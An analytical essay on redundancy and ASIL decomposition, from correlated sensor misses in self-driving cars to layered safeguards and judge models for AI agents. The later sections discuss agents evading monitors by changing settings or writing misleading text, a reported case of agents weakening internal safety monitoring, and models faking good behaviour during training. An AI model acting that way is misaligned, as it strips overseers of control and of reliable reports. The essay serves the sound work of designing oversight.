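Each sensor misses about one object in 1,000 overall. Multiplying the rates gives a predicted joint miss rate of one in a million, but the true rate is about 25 in a million, and 99% of those joint misses happen in fog. The correlation between the two sensors' misses is only about 0.02, which a team could easily dismiss, yet it makes joint misses 25 times as common as the multiplied rates predict.

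Now suppose that fog doesn't affect the second sensor, which instead has equal trouble with low sun, again for 1% of objects and never at the same time as fog. Each sensor misses as many objects as before, but only about 0.75 objects in a million are missed by both, slightly fewer than independence predicts. (With different sensors, the variance in the formula becomes the covariance of their difficulties, which can be negative.) The main reason to combine radar with a camera is that they have trouble in different conditions.

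ISO 21448 also allows the remedy of restricting the function. If the car in the first example did not drive itself in fog, joint misses would fall to about 0.25 per million objects, but self-driving would be unavailable for 1% of the encounters. The restriction also requires a reliable way to detect fog, which a sensor can't provide if it can't detect that it has fogged up.

Experiments suggest that real redundancy often falls well short of independence. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated a classic test with 48 versions of a program, all written by AI agents. Over a million inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, against about 115 if they had failed independently. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) looked at neural networks and found a correlation close to 0.60 even between the most diverse ones. Groups of up to five networks performed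 worse than independence would predict, even when they were retrained to be more independent or given different simulated sensors.

Those were simple classification problems, and the figure may not apply to driving. But if two sensors each missed one object in 1,000 and their misses had a correlation of 0.60, both would miss the same 600 or so objects in a million, so the second sensor would remove only two-fifths of the misses.

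### Proposals for redundant perception

One response is to widen the search for dependent failures. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* applies decomposition to the whole chain from camera, radar and lidar to the decision algorithms, and proposes ways to include SOTIF shortcomings in the analysis. This is the right direction, but engineers can't list every circumstance that might confuse two neural networks the way they can list shared power supplies and clocks. They would also have to measure how often the networks fail together.

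Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, propose three or more redundant learned components. Each would use different kinds of input, or a different model, training data and development team. They base this on the hardware part of ISO 26262, which treats a combination of three or more independent faults as safe because it is very unlikely. They believe wrong outputs from three independent networks could count as safe for the same reason.

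The argument has two acknowledged weaknesses. First, it treats a wrong output as a component failure, whereas ISO 21448 treats it as a performance limitation. Werling and colleagues note that ISO 21448 specifically opposes equating insufficiencies with faults because the two need different measures. Second, the argument requires independence, which a shared triggering condition removes. Morikawa and Matsubara also don't promise a lower rating, since each network may still need measures at the original ASIL.

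In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) look for redundancy inside one large transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Each sensor has its own encoder, which converts raw data into numerical features, and the model merges these into a shared representation. If the camera fails, the lidar features should still be available. They compare this design to decomposition, and the separate encoders to the requirement for freedom from common causes.

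The comparison is weak because everything after the encoders is shared. The implementation outlined in the paper shares even more. It projects the lidar data onto the camera's image plane, combines it with the camera feed, and passes the result through a single vision transformer. A calibration error or a fault in that transformer would affect the data from both sensors. The paper reports no experiment and leaves verifying the independence to future work. Such a model may well cope better with a dirty lens, which is useful, but that doesn't justify a lower ASIL.

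*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for the opposite design, with two separate sensing channels, each able to drive the car if the other becomes unavailable. When a car instead merges all its sensors into one picture of the world, the sensors aren't independent, even if their fields of view overlap, because the system relies on all of them. Separate channels come closer to what 5.4.4 requires, but they mean building two complete perception systems, and the channels would still have to fail under different conditions.

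### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024) is the car industry's specification for AI in safety-related systems. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It covers AI that performs a function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so it applies to learned monitors.

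Hazard analysis is outside that scope, so an AI system inherits its safety requirements, and any ASIL, from the analysis of the whole vehicle.

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 refers to "architectural redundancy patterns" adapted from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a general technical report that covers supervision with constraints, ensembles of models and diversity. An informative annex gives guidance on architectural measures but sets no requirements. Another clause covers monitoring in the field and the retraining, revalidation and reapproval of models. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, any modified AI system needs new approval before release. The monitor in the simulated car became less effective as the network improved, so that approval ought to cover the network and its monitor together.

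ISO/PAS 8800 does not appear to address decomposition. Neither the introduction nor the table of contents mentions it. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the annex that compares ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning has headings for Parts 4 and 6, on system and software development, but none for Part 9. The most natural reading is that decomposition is still allowed for AI systems under the same two conditions.

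Commentators go further than the text. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) lists redundancy among the measures that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends, which is fair, but recommending redundancy doesn't permit lowering an ASIL. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor at, for example, ASIL B, and describes this as a perfect fit for decomposition. But under the table of permitted splits, a B(D) monitor requires B(D) for the AI component, so engineers would still have to develop the network at level B, which they were hoping to avoid.

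*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) places AI models under ISO/PAS 8800 and keeps conventional parts of an AI system, such as a program that prepares the data, under ISO 26262. Werling and colleagues add that ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't vary its implementation methods by integrity level. If they are right, decomposition would be of little use for a learned component even where the conditions for it hold. Lowering a conventional program from ASIL D to ASIL B removes a good deal of work, but developers would use the same methods for a neural network at either level.

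BSI, the British standards body, has published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). It applies the specification to a camera-based stop-sign detector in a vehicle with several parallel information channels. Hawkins starts with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and uses the vehicle's braking distance to derive a requirement to detect stop signs correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The detector's requirements are numerical, and Hawkins doesn't use the parallel channels to split an ASIL.

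The fog problem also applies to the 95% figure, this time across successive frames from one camera. Each sign appears in many frames, so if detection failed independently in each one, the vehicle would almost never miss a sign in all of them. But a sign that is hard to detect in one frame is usually hard to detect in the next. An average of 95% over all frames could mean that the detector briefly loses every sign, or that it misses one sign in twenty in every frame. The second would be much more dangerous, so the target needs to apply to each sign as well as to the average.

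Hawkins also restates what ISO/PAS 8800 requires of the design. The team must define sufficient architectural or development measures to reduce the risk from AI errors, and give an argument that they are effective. It must also report to the engineers responsible for the wider system any part of the input space where the AI system does not meet its requirements. In the example, the chosen model keeps its required accuracy until simulated haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale, so the team would report thicker haze. If the team for another channel also reports thick haze, the engineers have found a dependence between the channels that they would have missed by searching only for shared hardware.

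## Layered safeguards around AI models and agents

Developers protect AI models and agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) with several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and have a second model or fixed rules check each action before the agent takes it. In *ASIL Decomposition (Automotive)*, Ozzie Gooen proposes applying the car industry's ASIL decomposition rule, from ISO 26262, to such combinations. The proposal is part of the Delegation Risk framework of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a non-profit research group.

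### The Delegation Risk proposal

The framework's *Introduction* defines Delegation Risk as the expected damage from delegating a task, calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible harm by its damage and adding the results. The framework is meant to make a system safe through its architecture, so that nobody has to trust any one component completely.

Gooen's example is a critical AI decision that must go wrong with a probability below 10⁻⁸. A learned component and a rule-based check each carry the requirement at "ASIL B equivalent", and the system acts only when both agree. Three rules give the risk of a combination, where $R$ is a component's Delegation Risk and $D$ the damage from a failure:

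| When harm occurs | Combined risk | Example in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Only if both components fail | $R_1 R_2 / D$ | 1,000 × 1,000 / 100,000 = 10 |
| If either component fails | $R_1 + R_2$ | 500 + 300 = 800 |
| If a checker misses the failure | $R\,(1 - \text{coverage})$ | 10,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 500 |

The checker rule is correct, but its answer depends heavily on coverage, which is hard to measure. In the example, reducing coverage from 95% to 90% doubles the remaining harm to 1,000 dollars, although the two checkers would look much the same in a short test. A team would need to see the checker catch every one of about 59 realistic failures to be 95% confident that coverage is at least 95%. Even then, retraining the model could change the coverage, as it did in the simulated car.

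The rule for two components that must both fail assumes independence and has no term for anything else. If each fails with probability $p$ and their failures have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

In the table's example, each component fails 1% of the time. A correlation of only 0.1 between their failures would raise the combined risk from $10 to $109.

Gooen gets some details of ISO 26262 wrong. Gooen lists A + A as a permitted split of ASIL C, but two redundant elements at level A aren't enough for C, which needs at least B + A. The paper also treats ASILs as failure rates, which they aren't. Gooen gives ASIL B a rate of 10⁻⁷ in one place and 10⁻⁴ in another, where 10⁻⁴ is multiplied by itself to get the 10⁻⁸ listed for ASIL D.

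The proposal's braking example has a more serious problem. A camera network detects obstacles and a lidar-based detector confirms them, both at level B. If the car brakes only after confirmation, it won't brake when either detector misses an obstacle, so the risks of a miss add instead of multiplying. Requiring agreement provides redundancy against unwanted actions, such as an agent deleting a database, but makes necessary actions, such as braking, more likely to be missed.

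In the framework's *Delegation Risk* overview, an AI system that deploys code carries 1,000 dollars of expected harm from bugs and 100 from malicious code. Gooen adds a verifier that catches 99% of malicious deployments, which cuts the 100 dollars to 1. The total for the whole system should then fall from 1,770 dollars to 1,671, but Gooen gives 671. That figure omits the 1,000 dollars for bugs, although Gooen never claims that the verifier catches them. People could easily make the same mistake about a real monitor, which may catch one kind of failure well and another hardly at all.

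According to *About This Site*, Gooen wrote the documentation in a few days with substantial help from Claude, Anthropic's language model, and the framework's formulas and numbers are "illustrative, not validated". The documentation's list of ways AI components can depend on each other is more useful than the arithmetic. Two components may share training data or an architecture, the same input may fool both, or both may meet conditions unlike anything in their training. Gooen advises developers to give AI components less credit than the calculation suggests, and to include fallbacks that don't use AI.

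### Hazard ratings and levels of rigour

ASIL decomposition starts from a hazard rated by severity, exposure and controllability, and AI safeguards have no agreed equivalent of that rating. Severity is fairly easy to apply to AI. Exposure is harder, because the dangerous situation may be a request that an attacker designed and will repeat if it works. Controllability assumes a driver who can step in, but an agent may finish a harmful action before anyone reviews it.

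Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that it is unclear which hazardous events developers should identify for the most capable models. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that there is no stable scientific consensus and that safety practices are often inconsistent with established risk management.

AI safeguards also have no scale of rigour to divide. The closest equivalent is the levels in AI companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which Feakins and colleagues call a potential analogue of safety integrity levels. But these levels concern what a model can do and which protections it then needs. They don't grade how carefully a team built a particular filter, so they can't be used to decide when two ordinary filters may replace one better one. Feakins and colleagues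 think equivalent standards for AI would be worth developing, though they acknowledge long-standing reservations about integrity levels in other industries.

Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute borrowed safety cases from industries such as nuclear power but left out much of the method. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AI safety cases mostly try to show that a finished model lacks dangerous capabilities or behaves well in tests. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and its test results are only part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate arguments for separate stages, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the others.

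Careful decisions during training probably reveal less about a neural network than careful design reveals about an engine, so developers have to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues also expect formal methods to struggle with such networks. This counts against using decomposition, because a team whose only evidence for a safeguard is its test score can combine that score with those of other safeguards but has no development rigour to divide among them.

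### Redundancy and shared weaknesses

Refusal training and filters all let some harmful outputs through. As with the three perception channels in the Level 3 car, none of them satisfies the original requirement by itself, so the decomposition rule doesn't apply.

A safeguard can meet the condition if the requirement concerns access rather than judgement. If an agent must not delete a production database, withholding the password is enough, whatever the agent decides. Similarly, the small circuit in the door example only had to cut the power. No such simple check exists for a requirement that an agent must not deceive its users.

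Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far AI safety techniques share weaknesses. In their example, ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻¹⁰ if the failures are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated.

They then check seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Three techniques that fit easily into current practice share almost all their weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three could fail under any of these conditions:

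- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early on to fake good behaviour.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes the model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Other pairs of safeguards, such as debate and representation engineering, look better. In a debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations directly and doesn't depend on anyone's ability to judge answers. In theory, the only weakness the two methods clearly share is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations.

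Dung and Mai reached these ratings by reasoning, not experiment, and call their analysis exploratory. The ratings aren't entirely consistent with their text. The table shows no weakness to deception or collusion for iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, but they write that it may be prone to both. They also exclude monitoring, so their analysis doesn't cover how a model and its monitor might fail together.

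### Language models that fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured some of this dependence in language models by comparing 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and architectures.

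This matters most when a checker compares another model's answer with its own. A mismatch can raise an alarm if the two make different mistakes, but the checker approves any mistake it shares. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The 60% figure does not measure how often both models are wrong.

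Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the agreement between two models and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, so a score of zero means no more agreement than chance. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a separate test, all nine judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy.

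Using a checker from a different company may reduce shared mistakes only a little. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

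Adding models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examined 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%, so joint failure was about 2.5 times as common as predicted (plausible range 1.7 to 3.4, given only 17 cases).

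Chen also proves that correlations between pairs can't determine how often three or more models fail together. Suppose three checkers each fail half the time, and the third fails exactly when the first two both fail or both work. Any two of them fail independently, yet all three fail together a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if all three were independent. A team with three safeguards therefore has to measure how often all three fail together.

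Those experiments used exam questions, forecasts and maths problems. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards for agents on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them harmful enough to block. One safeguard was a layer of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of an action. The others were four language models acting as judges. Two of the pairs gave these results:

| Pair | Missed by each | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
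|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{both miss})}{\ln g}$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the two miss rates. The two judges in the table are worth about 1.3 layers, and the rules with a judge about 2.1. Under a stricter count, in which passing an action to a human reviewer counts as a miss, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers and rules with a judge 1.9 to 2.1.

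This is good evidence for Gooen's idea of pairing a learned component with a rule-based check. It doesn't prove that the two are independent, and the data failed the independence test Yang had specified in advance. Independence also doesn't make a layer effective. The rule layer missed 53% of 87 harmful actions from areas that the rules did not target.

Yang also added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when the improved layer was combined with any three of the judges, the system stopped no more harmful actions than before. A team that tested only the rule layer would have measured an improvement that did not make the whole system safer.

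### A component that can act on its checker

The comparison with cars is weakest for freedom from interference. Memory protection works in a car because a faulty program doesn't try to get around it. A capable model can find routes that the engineers never listed, such as changing a setting or writing text that misleads the monitor. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, which is a breach of freedom from interference.

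An agent without hostile aims may still bypass its monitor if the monitor keeps it from finishing its task. The possible routes depend on the model's abilities, so a model upgrade can open a new one even if the architecture stays the same. A dependent failure analysis of the old model would not reveal the new route.

One response is to use checks that are not learned. Persuasion does not work on a fixed rule, and Yang's rule layer and judges missed few of the same cases. But an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

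Separating access gives stronger protection. If the monitor runs where the agent has no account, and the agent can act only through a component that waits for the monitor's approval, the agent can't switch the monitor off or bypass it. The Delegation Risk framework recommends this kind of restriction, giving each component only the privilege, context and autonomy it needs. This separation is the nearest equivalent to the separate door circuit, but it is harder to arrange for an agent that maintains the company's own software, since that software may include the monitor. The agent can also still try to influence the monitor through what it writes, because the monitor has to read it.

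Assuming imperfect independence, as Gooen advises, adds a safety margin. Yang's two judges together missed nearly five times as many harmful actions as multiplying their individual miss rates predicts, which gives some idea of how large the margin should be. But a margin based on averages offers little protection against an attacker, or a model, that searches for actions the safeguards miss. In Yang's test, which included no such adversary, the rules and one judge both missed only seven of 560 harmful actions, but an adversary that found one of the seven could use it repeatedly.

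Testing the whole system avoids the need to assume that its safeguards are independent. It can also reveal failures that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its existing evaluations had missed. Before restoring limited access, the company built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions.

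As with self-driving cars, however, such tests can't show that failure rates are very low. If a set of safeguards stopped all 560 harmful actions in a test like Yang's, its true miss rate could still be about 0.5%. Demonstrating Gooen's target of 10⁻⁸ would take about 300 million harmful actions without a miss.

A team would also have to repeat the test whenever a model changed, and it might not know about the change. In 50 of 112 batches for one of Yang's judges, the service used a different version of the model from the one requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was a field that recorded which model had answered each call.
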